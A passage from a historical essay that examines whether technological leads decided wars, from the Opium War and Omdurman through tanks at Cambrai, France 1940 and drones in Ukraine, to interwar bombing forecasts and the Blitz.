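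The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer belonging to the East India Company, joined the fleet in November 1840. She was 184 feet long and carried two 32-pounder guns, several smaller ones and a rocket launcher, according to The Victorian Web. Her most useful feature was a flat bottom that drew at most six feet of water, so she could cross mudflats that stopped large warships. On 7 January 1841 she landed 600 Indian soldiers near the forts at Chuanbi, which guarded the approach to Canton, shelled the defences and blew up a war junk with a rocket. The battle lasted an hour and left about 500 Chinese soldiers dead and 38 men wounded on the British side.

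In the First Opium War, steamers gave the British access to China's interior, but the Royal Navy could already win at sea without them. The Victorian Web gives the steamer *Nemesis* too much credit when it says that British technology, with the ship as its embodiment, enabled "a mere commercial firm" to defeat China's navy. In November 1839, a year before the *Nemesis* arrived, two British sailing ships fought 29 Chinese vessels off the forts where she would later fight, sinking several and suffering one man wounded. In 1842, steamers towed the sailing warships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal carried grain north to Beijing. The British took the city, cut the canal and went on to Nanjing, and the emperor's envoys accepted their terms.

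A British report of 1847 put British combat losses at 69 killed and 451 wounded, and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000. A more recent estimate is much lower, at about 3,100 Chinese killed and 4,500 wounded, but the fighting was very one-sided by either count. Disease was a greater danger to the British than the Chinese army was. Between July and December 1840 alone, 448 of their men died of illness and other causes outside combat.

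Bad information made China's position worse. Lin Zexu, the official in charge at Canton, reported the defeat of 1839 as a victory, and the emperor grasped the threat only when the British fleet approached Beijing the following August.

Yet China did not lose its independence. The Treaty of Nanjing opened five ports, ceded Hong Kong and imposed a large indemnity. The dynasty survived until 1912, although the war weakened it and later treaties forced further concessions. Britain wanted trade and had no plan to govern China, and 12,000 men could hardly have done so.

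### Omdurman, 1898

The Battle of Omdurman in Sudan is the clearest case of superior firepower. On 2 September 1898 Herbert Kitchener commanded 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers. BritishBattles lists 44 guns and 20 Maxims on land, and another 36 guns and 24 Maxims on ten river steamers. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* estimates that the Khalifa, the ruler of the Mahdist state, had between 35,000 and 52,000 men. Most carried spears and swords, and a minority had old rifles.

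The Mahdists charged across open ground at dawn. British artillery opened fire at 3,000 yards, HistoryNet recounts, and Maxim guns cut down those who came closer. By the end of the day, about 12,000 Mahdists were dead, 13,000 were wounded and 5,000 had been captured. Kitchener's army had 48 dead and 382 wounded, so about 250 Mahdists died for each of his soldiers killed.

The Khalifa's tactics made this possible by letting the invading army fight a defensive battle at Omdurman. Some of his commanders had urged a night attack, which would have made the British guns far less effective. *Imperialism and War Technology* treats the habit of attacking as a major reason why African and Asian armies lost, because rapid-firing weapons favoured the defender. European armies learned the same lesson when they fought one another in 1914.

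The Mahdists had also beaten armies with modern weapons before. In 1883 they destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men that had artillery and machine guns, after it ran short of water in the desert, and in 1885 they took Khartoum. Kitchener therefore spent more than two years preparing. Churchill (1902) devotes a chapter of *The River War* to the desert railway that Kitchener's engineers built to supply the army and carry gunboats, in pieces, past the Nile's rapids.

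Omdurman fits the argument's prediction as closely as any other battle, but even it did not quite end the war. The Khalifa escaped with a large force and died in battle in November 1899. But his state had lost its capital and the core of its army in a day, and it never recovered.

### Ethiopia at Adwa, 1896

Two and a half years before Omdurman, an Italian army tried to subdue Ethiopia and lost. About 17,700 Italian and Eritrean soldiers with 56 guns fought about 100,000 Ethiopians under the emperor Menelik II at Adwa on 1 March 1896. Estimates of the dead on the Italian side run to 6,000 or more, and perhaps 3,000 were taken prisoner. Probably between 4,000 and 7,000 Ethiopians were killed. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

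Most of Menelik's soldiers had rifles, and they had about forty pieces of artillery. Menelik had spent two decades collecting these weapons. European armies kept replacing their rifles with newer models, which left huge numbers of serviceable old ones for sale. France and Russia were glad to see Italy fail, and Italy itself had supplied thousands of rifles while it hoped to make Menelik a client. He paid with ivory, gold and the proceeds of his own conquests to the south, where his opponents had few guns. Many of the Italians at Adwa carried a rifle designed in 1870, so the two armies' small arms were nearly equal.

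At Omdurman, the Mahdists' best rifles were about as old as many of Menelik's, but the Mahdists had far fewer of them. A few samples of a weapon are easy to buy but do very little for an army of 50,000. The Mahdists' workshops made poor ammunition, and Britain and Egypt controlled most of the routes by which they might have bought more arms.

Menelik was lucky as well. His army was running out of food and might have gone home within days if the Italians had waited. Instead, they advanced at night with a bad map, and their columns lost touch with one another. Buying weapons did not protect Ethiopia for good, because it could not make its own. Italy returned in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, took the capital in seven months and stayed until 1941.

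### Japan after 1853

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy entered Edo Bay with four warships, two of them steamers, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japanese officials had a fair idea of what might follow a refusal, because Chinese accounts of the Opium War had quickly reached Japan. The shogun's government gave way in 1854, and by 1858 it had signed treaties that limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts. Japan submitted, in the argument's sense of the word, but it gave up only part of its freedom of action and kept its territory, government and taxes.

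Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, tried to resist. Western ships bombarded them in 1863 and 1864, and both domains then bought Western rifles and ships. Their armies led the overthrow of the shogunate in 1868. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, so it no longer had to ask some 260 lords for soldiers and money. In 1873 it introduced conscription and a land tax payable in cash. The tax gave it a predictable income, which it spent on arsenals, railways, schools and foreign instructors. By 1880 the army was adopting a rifle of Japanese design.

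Japan defeated China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05. China had bought modern weapons too, and its two German-built battleships were larger than anything in the Japanese fleet. But regional officials controlled separate Chinese fleets, and most of those fleets stayed out of the war. In 1905 Japan still bought its largest warships from Britain, but it had copied the organisation needed to pay for them, crew them and keep them supplied.

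This took about forty years, and Japan needed rivals to leave it alone for that long. Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali, built factories and a large modern army early in the nineteenth century, but in 1841 Britain and its allies forced him to cut the army to 18,000 men because he had threatened to break up the Ottoman Empire, which they wanted to preserve. Japan in the 1850s and 1860s threatened no major power, and the Crimean War and then the American Civil War kept several of the powers busy.

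### How large a gap, and for how long

Outright conquests occurred where the gap in military technology was very large. The Mexica and the Incas had no iron weapons, horses or gunpowder, and could not have acquired them in quantity in the two years Cortés needed. In the nineteenth century the gap was widest from roughly the 1860s, when the first breech-loaders appeared, to the end of the century. Headrick writes that by then non-Western peoples were acquiring weapons and tactics that Europeans had used successfully for a generation. As a rough rule, conquest accompanied a lead of a generation or more over an opponent who could neither make the weapons nor buy enough of them. Ethiopia closed most of the gap in about twenty years and survived. China lost a war but kept its independence, although its guns were more than a century out of date in 1840.

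Ethiopia and Japan were exceptions. A state facing a lead of this size was usually in serious danger, and dozens of African and Asian states lost their independence in the same decades, including some that had bought rifles. Siam kept its independence without matching the colonial powers militarily, by giving up territory and because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies.

Conquest required more than a technological lead. The invader also needed local soldiers or allies, a way to survive the climate, transport that could carry an army to the capital, and rivals who would not arm the defender. Most importantly, the defenders could not attack the invader's home country. In January 1879 Zulu soldiers killed some 1,300 men of a British-led force at Isandlwana, but they had no way to threaten London. Britain sent more troops and ended the kingdom's independence by July. European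 governments could lose a battle and try again, while their opponents were usually fighting for survival from the start, a difference that would have mattered even if both sides had carried the same rifles.

### The five questions

1. **Could the target block the weapon?** Rarely in open battle. Mountains, deserts, night attacks and disease blocked it quite often, and the societies that used them lasted longer.
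2. **How long was the lead time?** In Mexico it outlasted the war by a wide margin. With industrial firearms it was about thirty to forty years for Europeans as a group, and much less against a state such as Ethiopia that could buy from their rivals.
3. **Could the holder make and deliver enough?** Industrial states could, once they had steamers, railways and quinine. Cortés and Pizarro could not, and made up the difference with indigenous armies.
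4. **What did the holder do with the advantage?** Spain conquered, as did Britain in Sudan. In China and Japan, Britain and the United States used force or the threat of it to get trade and legal privileges.
5. **How did the side without it fare?** The Aztec, Inca and Mahdist states disappeared, and in the Americas disease killed a large part of the population as well. China and Japan lost some of their freedom of action, which Japan had recovered by 1911. Ethiopia kept its independence for forty years, until Italy came back with weapons that it could not match.

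## Tanks, from Cambrai to Ukraine

In the colonial wars, the gap in weapons often lasted for decades. Tanks appeared in a war between industrial powers that could copy one another's machines within a few years, so they are a better test of whether a new weapon can decide a war between equals. The best evidence that it can is Germany's defeat of France in six weeks in 1940, although France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, and many of theirs were better.

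### Breaking into the trenches

By 1915 attackers on the Western Front had to cross open ground under machine-gun and artillery fire and then get through belts of barbed wire. Days of shelling could cut the wire, but it also revealed where the attack would come and churned up the ground. Even when the infantry captured the front trench, they had to continue at walking pace, beyond the range of most of their own guns, while the defenders' reserves arrived by train.

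The first British tank was an armoured box on caterpillar tracks. It flattened wire, crossed trenches and stopped most bullets, and its guns could silence a machine gun at close range. That helped infantry break into a trench system. But the tank moved no faster than a walking soldier, so it could not get through the whole system before the defenders' reserves arrived.

Britain had 49 tanks ready for their first attack, on the Somme on 15 September 1916. About a third broke down or got stuck before reaching the start line, but the British commander, Sir Douglas Haig, asked for a thousand more within days.

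### Cambrai and Amiens

At Cambrai on 20 November 1917 the British had 476 tanks, 378 for fighting and the rest for supply and other support. Because the tanks could crush the barbed wire, the artillery did not need to shell it for days beforehand. About a thousand guns opened fire as the attack began, without the usual ranging shots. The British advanced up to 8 kilometres and gained more ground in six hours than in three months at Ypres that year, and church bells rang in Britain to celebrate.

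By the end of the day 179 tanks were out of action. German fire had knocked out 65, another 71 had broken down, and most of the rest had got stuck. One tank had brought down a canal bridge that the British needed for their advance. Only about half the tanks could still run on the second day, and German reinforcements were arriving.

On 30 November the Germans counter-attacked. After a short bombardment, small groups of infantry went around the strongpoints, leaving them to be dealt with later. By 7 December the British had given up most of their gains, and the Germans had also taken some British ground further south. The British lost about 44,000 men in the battle and the Germans about 55,000. Germany had no tank force at Cambrai, but its infantry and artillery broke through the British front almost as quickly as British tanks had broken through the German one.

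At Amiens on 8 August 1918, the Allies advanced more than 11 kilometres in a day. The British sent 414 fighting tanks into action, but had 145 fit to fight on the second day, 85 on the third, 38 on the fourth and 6 on the fifth. Artillery and aircraft accounted for much of the success. British gunners had located 504 of the 530 German guns facing them before the attack started, and the Allies had about 1,900 aircraft to the Germans' 365.

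Germany built only about twenty tanks of its own design during the war, so Britain and France had a lead of about two years. They won, and tanks probably saved many of their soldiers' lives. But a naval blockade, failed German offensives and the arrival of more than a million Americans had also worn Germany down. From late August the Allies often attacked with few tanks and kept advancing.

### France, 1940

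By a widely used count, Germany had 2,439 tanks on 10 May 1940, France had about 3,250, and the Allies together had about 4,200. Six in ten of the German tanks were light models armed only with machine guns or a 20 mm cannon. Germany was so short of tanks that about half of those in its four newest armoured divisions were Czech-built, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The French Char B1 had armour up to 60 mm thick, which most German tank guns could not penetrate from the front. But in most French tanks the commander sat alone in the turret and had to load and fire the gun as well as give orders.

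Germany concentrated its tanks in ten armoured divisions, each with its own motorised infantry, artillery and engineers. Seven of the ten were in the army group that attacked through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Belgium and Luxembourg. France scattered many of its tanks among battalions that supported the infantry. German crews also had radios and could change direction together, while most French tanks had no radio. *Victory in the West 1940: Accident or Design*, in Quarterly Review, credits the German radios to General Heinz Guderian, who ordered them well before the war.

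The German air force bombed the French positions at Sedan, on the river Meuse, for most of 13 May, and some of the defenders fled. Germany was barely superior in the air. The historian Adam Tooze points out in *Germany's new form of war* that it achieved even this slight superiority only by committing its full air strength to the opening attack, which was an enormous risk.

The French high command expected the Ardennes to slow an attacker long enough for reserves to arrive, and it posted some of its weaker divisions there. Its best armies went north with the British to meet the attack they expected in Belgium and the Netherlands. HistoryNet judges that this move helped the Germans, whose tanks reached the Channel on 20 May and cut those armies off.

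Germany also had a good deal of luck. Its original plan would have sent the main attack into the Allies' strongest forces, and Hitler dropped it partly because a German officer carrying part of the plan crash-landed in Belgium in January. In May about 41,000 vehicles jammed the few roads through the Ardennes, where Allied bombers could have done great damage. Infantry had to row across the Meuse under fire before any tanks could follow. On 14 May Guderian drove west without waiting for the rest of the army.

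In *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013), the official German history of the campaign, Karl-Heinz Frieser argues that the victory was not inevitable and denies that Germany started with a doctrine of lightning war. He calls the French campaign an "improvised but successful Blitzkrieg" and the invasion of Russia a planned one that failed. The American historian Ernest May gives less weight to luck in *Strange Victory* (2000). He argues that German planners had studied how the French were likely to react and tested this in war games, while French commanders never seriously considered an attack through the Ardennes. May thinks France would almost certainly not have fallen as it did if its commanders had treated such an attack as even a worrying possibility.

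On either account, more tanks would probably not have saved France. The tank totals alone would have looked reassuring to the French, but Germany was ahead in how it used its tanks. Coletta's review of *War and the Engineers*, Lieber's book on technology and war, points to German reorganisation and experiment between the wars. Britain and France had invented the tank, but they lost to a country that the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden to have tanks and that openly began to build an armoured force only in the mid-1930s.

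France, a great power, fell within weeks even though it had tanks. Britain lost most of its army's heavy equipment in France but survived because German tanks could not cross the Channel. The Soviet Union had more than 20,000 tanks in June 1941, roughly six times as many as the invaders, and lost most of them by the end of the year. It survived because it had the space to retreat and the people and factories to replace its losses.

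### Mines and guided missiles

Before the Battle of Kursk in July 1943, the Soviet army knew roughly where the Germans would attack and had about three months to prepare. It laid nearly a million mines, dug one belt of trenches behind another, and grouped its anti-tank guns so that they could hit tanks from the side, where armour is thinner. In this approach, called defence in depth, the attackers lose machines and time at each belt, which lets the defenders bring up reserves. The Germans advanced about 15 kilometres in the north and 35 in the south and gave up within two weeks. The Soviet army lost several times as many tanks as the Germans, but it prevented a breakthrough.

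In October 1973 Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with Soviet guided missiles that could hit a tank up to 3 kilometres away. Israeli tanks attacked them with little infantry or artillery support, and the Israelis lost well over half their tanks near the canal in about a day. Some observers concluded that the tank was finished. But a missile's operator had to steer it by wire for up to half a minute, and shells landing nearby could ruin his aim. The Israelis began using artillery and infantry against the missile crews, and crossed the canal themselves ten days into the war.

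### Biddle and the Gulf War

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle offers a general explanation for results like these. According to *Transformation*, a review from the Ashbrook Center, his book *Military Power* stresses "force employment", meaning how an army uses its soldiers and weapons, over the technology and numbers that most theories start from. Modern weapons kill almost anything their crews can see, so soldiers survive by using cover, spreading out and moving in small groups. They also combine arms, with artillery making anti-tank crews take cover, infantry finding the ambushers that a tank crew cannot see, and tanks destroying the machine guns that stop infantry.

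The 1991 Gulf War looks like a counterexample. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996), an American-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands in less than six weeks and lost 240 dead. Its loss rate, fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, was less than a tenth of Israel's in its quick victory of 1967. Even the best published forecast of coalition losses was three times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

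Most people credited Western technology. Biddle objects that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing and that the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, fought back. American marines in 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than US Army units with modern M1A1s. In mock battles in the Mojave Desert, M1A1 units nearly always lost to well-trained Americans with simulated Soviet T-72s, Iraq's best tanks. Poor Iraqi soldiering does not fully explain the result either, because earlier armies had fought about as badly and still killed many more of their attackers.

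Biddle argues that the gaps in technology and skill multiplied each other. His main example is the battle of 73 Easting, which American cavalry fought in a sandstorm on 26 February. They destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one vehicle and one soldier to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles made each position visible from far away, and American shells went straight through them. Iraqi lookouts gave no warning. After weeks of air attack, many crews apparently mistook the first explosions for another air raid and ran from their tanks to the shelters.

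The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre, simulated the battle on a computer and changed a few conditions at a time. The American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

| American technology and skill | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1991 | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in 1991 | No warning | 5 |
| As in 1991 | Poor positions | about 2 |
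| As in 1991 | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
| Technology as in 1991, but a straggling attack | Poor positions and no warning | more than 25 |

Thermal sights let the Americans see about 1,600 metres further than the Iraqis through the storm. But a tank in a proper pit stays below ground until its crew sees a target, so thermal sights cannot detect it before then. Correcting only one of the two mistakes would hardly have helped the Iraqis. Biddle concludes that better technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies, and has much less effect when both sides are skilled.

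Several analysts disagreed with Biddle. Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or superior skill would have been enough alone. Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought the Coalition's better picture of the battlefield explained the result, and they accused Biddle of relying on a simulation of a single short battle. Biddle (1997) answered in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the simulation took up about eight of the article's forty pages and that the rest drew on the wider war. Press had called the M1 nearly invulnerable, but Biddle pointed out that Iraqi gunners had destroyed four M1A1s at Wadi al-Batin, where at least 76 Iraqi tanks had scored between four and eleven hits at point-blank range.

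Biddle also complained that Press had changed the question from why Coalition losses were extraordinarily low to why the war was one-sided. Press's question is the better one for judging whether a weapon is decisive, because a coalition that had lost 2,400 soldiers instead of 240 would still have freed Kuwait. In the simulation, Iraqis facing American forces with the technology and skill they had in 1991 inflict heavy losses only when they fight as well as Americans in every respect, which few armies can do. Even if Biddle is right about the mechanism, a large lead in technology may therefore come close to being decisive on the battlefield against an ordinary army.

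### Drones in Ukraine

Since 2022 small drones have disrupted armoured attacks in Ukraine, as guided missiles briefly did in 1973, but on a much larger scale. A pilot wearing video goggles steers a first-person-view drone, often costing a few hundred dollars, into a vehicle. *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (Reuters, 2026) describes a Ukrainian tank commander whose T-72 sat under netting and served as a fixed gun. By then, assaults by small groups of infantry had largely replaced armoured ones.

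Estimates of Russian tank losses vary widely. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claimed that Russia had lost 12,487 in *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of November 22, 2026* (2026). National Security Journal's *Russia Has Lost Thousands of Tanks in the Ukraine War* cites a count of just over 4,000 by Oryx, a group that lists only losses it can confirm from photographs or video. The true figure is probably between the two, because Oryx must miss some wrecks and armies repair many of the vehicles their enemies claim to have destroyed.

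*Pressure on the Tank?* reports an estimate by the French analyst Léo Péria-Peigné that drones accounted for about half of tank losses in 2025. In many of those cases, a mine, artillery or a breakdown had already stopped the tank.

Ukraine's count of Russian tank losses for 2026 passed 1,000 in November, according to Vivdych's *Six Eiffel Towers' worth of steel* (2026). That is about three tanks a day, compared with about eight a day from the invasion to the end of 2025. The main reason is probably that Russia has exposed fewer tanks. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 kilometres of the front in the first 24 days of August 2025, according to *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI. In May 2023 it had found 470 on the southern part of the front alone. Trench Art's *The Great Winter Tank Hunt*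 (2026) estimates that Russia still has at least as many tanks as before the invasion because it has restored old ones.

Tanks can still attack when other arms protect them. RUSI describes Ukrainian units that spend days finding and destroying enemy drone pilots, guns and supply routes before they send in a few tanks with infantry, preferably in bad weather and under heavy jamming. A tank with suitable extra armour can survive 10 to 15 drone hits with only repairable damage. Ukrainian officers put losses at 5 to 10 per cent in successful attacks of this kind and up to 50 per cent in failed attacks by other methods. These figures fit Biddle's theory, but they compare successes with failures, which exaggerates how much the method helps.

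*Ukraine sent a spiked tank and a Bradley into Russian drone fire* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones were escorting armoured vehicles into battle by October 2026. In December, *Can Ukraine break the deadlock at the front?* (The Irish Times, 2026) described two Ukrainian commanders who say they have a formula for advancing under drones with few losses. It is too early to know whether the formula will work along a whole front.

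Drones have not been decisive for either side. Ukraine created a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which its drones could find and attack Russian forces, but Russia copied Ukraine's methods and reduced the advantage.

### The five questions

1. **Could the target block the weapon?** Yes, from the beginning. German artillery knocked out dozens of tanks on the first day at Cambrai. Later defenders used mines, missiles and drones, and attackers found ways around most of these.
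2. **How long was the lead time?** Britain and France had about two years in the First World War. In 1940 Germany had no lead in the machines, and its lead in using them lasted two or three years. Iraq had thousands of tanks in 1991 but was far behind in sights, ammunition and aircraft.
3. **Could the holder make and deliver enough?** In 1917 and 1918 it could for a day or two, until most of the tanks had broken down or been hit. By 1940 tanks could keep going for weeks, but they still needed fuel, repairs and a land route.
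4. **What did the holder do with the advantage?** It attacked. In 1991 the Coalition stopped once it had freed Kuwait.
5. **How did the side without it fare?** Germany in 1918 had very few tanks and lost the war, along with its monarchy and some territory, but survived as a state. Iraq lost Kuwait and much of its army, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. France, which had plenty of tanks, suffered the worst defeat of the three.

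## The bomber that would always get through, 1921 to 1945

Between the wars, many people believed that bombers were unstoppable, a claim nobody could sustain for long about tanks. British ministers, officials and psychiatrists expected the next war to open with the ruin of London, and they planned for it in detail. They underestimated air defences and were even more wrong about the effects of bombing when those defences failed.

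### The case for the first blow

Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer whom the army had jailed during the First World War for criticising its commanders, gave the fullest version of the theory in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He argued that a defender needs far more aircraft than an attacker, because the defender does not know which target the enemy will choose and aircraft arrive too fast for help to come from elsewhere. If an enemy with an air force of strength X can reach twenty targets, each target needs its own force of X, so the defender needs twenty times as many aircraft as the attacker. Douhet thought anti-aircraft guns were no better, and compared chasing a plane with them to following a homing pigeon on a bicycle.

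He then estimated how much an attacker could destroy. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. A circle ten times as wide has a hundred times the area, so destroying it would take 10 tons. Bomb casings would bring the load to 20 tons, which ten aircraft could carry at 2 tons each. A country with 1,000 bombers, half of them flying on any day, could therefore destroy fifty such circles daily. Explosives would demolish the buildings, incendiaries would burn them, and gas would keep the firefighters away.

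The last step in Douhet's argument was that the people being bombed would rise up and demand peace before their army and navy had even mobilised. His evidence was thin. At Brescia, during a funeral for air raid victims, a mourner had mistaken a bird for an enemy plane and started a panic. Treviso, his more detailed example, had taken about 75 tons of bombs in 32 raids over two and a half years and was still standing. He argued that the same tonnage dropped in a single day would have destroyed it.

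He concluded that air warfare "admits of no defense, only offense". He thought a country should endure the enemy's bombing and drop more bombs sooner, preferably on the enemy's airfields. If both sides had such a force, whoever struck first would have the advantage, and the loser would have to accept any terms. This is nearly the whole argument about decisive weapons. It assumes that the defender cannot tell where the bombers are going and that civilian morale will collapse quickly.

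### An attempt to ban bombing

The well-known phrase "the bomber will always get through" comes from Stanley Baldwin (1932), in *A Fear for the Future*, a speech to the House of Commons on 10 November. Baldwin was a former prime minister and the leading Conservative in a coalition government. He asked members to picture fighters searching a hundred cubic miles of cloud for aircraft at 20,000 feet. He said the only defence was to attack, which meant killing more women and children more quickly than the enemy did.

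Baldwin was speaking in a debate on disarmament, and he wanted to show that half-measures were useless. If a treaty limited the size of aircraft, chemists would develop stronger explosives, and no country fighting for survival would keep a promise not to bomb. He thought the world should abolish air forces if it could. But any airliner was a potential bomber, and nobody knew how to put civil aviation under international control. The Spectator (1932) wondered whether he meant to propose abolishing flying. According to *It's that quote again — II* (2019), a post on the history blog Airminded, British newspapers of the 1930s seldom quoted the phrase, which owes some of its fame to later writers.

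The disarmament conference at Geneva, which opened in February 1932, stalled on these points. In 1933 Britain proposed a ban on bombing but wanted an exception for policing "outlying regions", because the RAF was using bombers to control rebellious districts of the empire cheaply. Other governments resented the exception. Airliners also remained a problem, because a country that scrapped its bombers expected to lose its capital if a neighbour converted its airliners. This was an extreme form of the worst outcome in Jervis's Stag Hunt. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference petered out the next year.

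### Fifty casualties a ton

Richard Titmuss (1950), in *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of his official history of wartime social policy, traced the British forecasts to the Air Staff's 1924 estimate of the casualties each ton of bombs would cause. Almost the only data came from the German raids of the First World War. About 300 tons had fallen on the whole country and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton, including 1,413 deaths. In London the ratio was 52 per ton for sixteen night raids and 121 for two day raids. The Air Staff settled on 50 per ton for crowded areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

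Planners then raised the tonnage they expected. The worst raid of the First World War had dropped 3 tons on London. Their estimate was 75 tons a day in 1922, 644 in 1937 and 700 in 1939, with perhaps 3,500 on the first day. Each time, officials assumed fifty casualties a ton. By 1937 most senior people in the civil departments no longer knew where that figure came from, Titmuss recounts in *The Expected Consequences*. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated war planning, assumed sixty days of bombing. At about 600 tons a day and 50 casualties a ton, this comes to 1.8 million casualties, and the committee expected 600,000 killed and 1,200,000 injured.

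Reports from Spain seemed to confirm the worst predictions. The 42 tons of bombs dropped on Barcelona in March 1938 had reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, so the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. The Home Office considered mass graves and lime, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. A committee of eminent psychiatrists thought that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

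### Munich and the switch to fighters

The RAF's first response was to build bombers. Its 1923 plan called for 52 squadrons at home, 35 of them bombers, and the expansion schemes that began in 1934 also favoured bombers, partly to deter Germany. In December 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, persuaded the Cabinet to give fighters priority, against the Air Staff's advice. He argued that Britain needed to survive the opening attack, not match Germany's bomber numbers, because its trade and navy would give it an advantage in a long war. Fighters were also cheaper, and the Treasury's wish to save money probably influenced the decision as much as any insight into air defence.

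Few of the new fighters were ready when Hitler threatened war over Czechoslovakia's border districts in September 1938, and only five British squadrons had Hurricanes. The government handed out about 38 million gas masks and dug trenches in the parks. London's police commissioner had already asked for about 17,000 regular soldiers to prevent panic. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, told the Cabinet that while flying home up the Thames he had imagined a German bomber on the same course. At Munich, he and the French agreed to let Germany take the districts.

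That same month General Hellmuth Felmy reported to his superiors that the German air force could do little more than disrupt Britain from bases in Germany. The British feared an attack that Germany could not yet make. That fear was one reason for the Munich agreement, because the forecasts of bombing made refusing Hitler's demands look far more dangerous than it was. Chamberlain also hoped that the agreement would satisfy Hitler, and neither France nor the British dominions wanted to fight.

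The threat worked again in March 1939, when Hermann Göring told the Czechoslovak president that he would bomb Prague, and the president signed his country over to Germany. The threat was not the only cause, since German troops were already moving and Czechoslovakia had lost its border fortifications in the Munich agreement. Blagden warned that a list of wars would miss bloodless successes like this one. Germany also acquired Czech tanks that it later used against France. Britain gained a year to build fighters, and historians still disagree about which side benefited more from the delay.

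### How the fighters found the bombers

Early in 1935 the Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft. It could not, but his assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy to be detected. On 26 February, twenty-seven months after Baldwin's speech, they used a BBC transmitter at Daventry to detect a bomber up to 8 miles away.

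By September 1939 about twenty radar stations covered the east and south coasts. Each sent out short pulses, and the time an echo took to return gave the aircraft's distance. Aircraft flying high could be detected 100 miles or more away. Operators telephoned their reports to a central room, where staff compared them and removed mistakes. Once raiders crossed the coast, volunteers with binoculars tracked them. Controllers on the ground followed the fighters' positions by an automatic radio signal and radioed them a course and height. Germany also had good radar, but in 1940 it had nothing like this organisation, which Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, had spent four years putting together.

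Fighters could now wait on the ground until they were needed, and the same squadrons could cover many targets. Douhet's twenty-to-one ratio had depended on the defender not knowing where the bombers would strike, so it no longer held. Fighters had also improved. The Hurricane and the Spitfire, which entered service in 1937 and 1938, were faster than any German bomber and carried eight guns.

*The Battle of Britain*, a chapter in the RAF's official history, puts the German force against Britain in August 1940 at about 3,500 aircraft. Fighter Command had 704 ready to fly. Between 10 July and 31 October, Germany lost 1,733 aircraft and Fighter Command lost 915. At the time, the RAF claimed to have shot down 2,692 (Devitt 2020, *Citizen Airman 2*). On 15 September alone it claimed 183 but had shot down 56. The claims were too high because several pilots often reported shooting down the same aircraft.

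The Battle of Britain was close for a fortnight. From 24 August the Germans concentrated on airfields in the south-east, and Britain lost fighters faster than it built them. According to the official history, three more weeks at that rate would have used up the reserves. Pilots were even scarcer, averaging 16 per squadron instead of 26. Dowding wrote in his despatch, printed in The Gazette, that most of his squadrons were fit only to fight unescorted bombers. On 7 September the Germans switched their attacks to London, and Fighter Command began to recover. The German escorts had fuel for only about ten minutes over the city, and the bombers could not survive by day without them. From October the bombers came almost entirely at night.

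Most German bombers had got through even in daylight. A defence against ordinary explosives does not have to stop every bomber, because the attacker must keep coming back. Shooting down 5 per cent of the bombers on each raid can be enough, since a force that cannot replace those losses has about a fifth of its aircraft left after thirty raids.

### The Blitz against the forecast

Baldwin was right about bombing at night. Neither guns nor fighters could reliably find a bomber in the dark until the spring of 1941, when radar sets small enough for aircraft began to work properly. London and other cities therefore went through eight months of bombing with very little protection. Basil Collier (1957), in *The Defense of the United Kingdom*, another official history, judges that these raids "never brought the enemy within sight of inflicting a decisive stroke". This is the stronger evidence against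 the theory, because the bombers did get through, as it assumed, and the raids still weren't decisive.

| | Forecast before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | About 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 43,000 in the Blitz; 62,464 in the whole war |
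| Public reaction | Mass panic and neurosis | Fear and exhaustion, but no collapse |

In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss blames the forecasts on uncritical use of data from the old raids, a lack of research on high explosive and an exaggerated idea of German strength. Shelters and evacuation, which Londoners had largely lacked in 1917, also saved many lives. Both were in place by the time Germany began attacking London in earnest, a year into the war. The ratio of 16 for the whole country, which the Air Staff had in 1924, would have been almost right. That was partly luck, because it included raids on much less populated places.

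The planners overestimated deaths and underestimated the damage to houses, so the government had stocked up on burial forms but was short of places to sleep for people who had lost their homes. For every civilian killed, thirty-five were bombed out of their homes, and by June 1941 about 2.25 million people had been homeless for at least a time.

### Germany and Japan

Bombing had one early success. The Dutch army surrendered on 14 May 1940, hours after German bombers had burned the centre of Rotterdam and while Germany was threatening to do the same to Utrecht. But German troops had already overrun much of the country.

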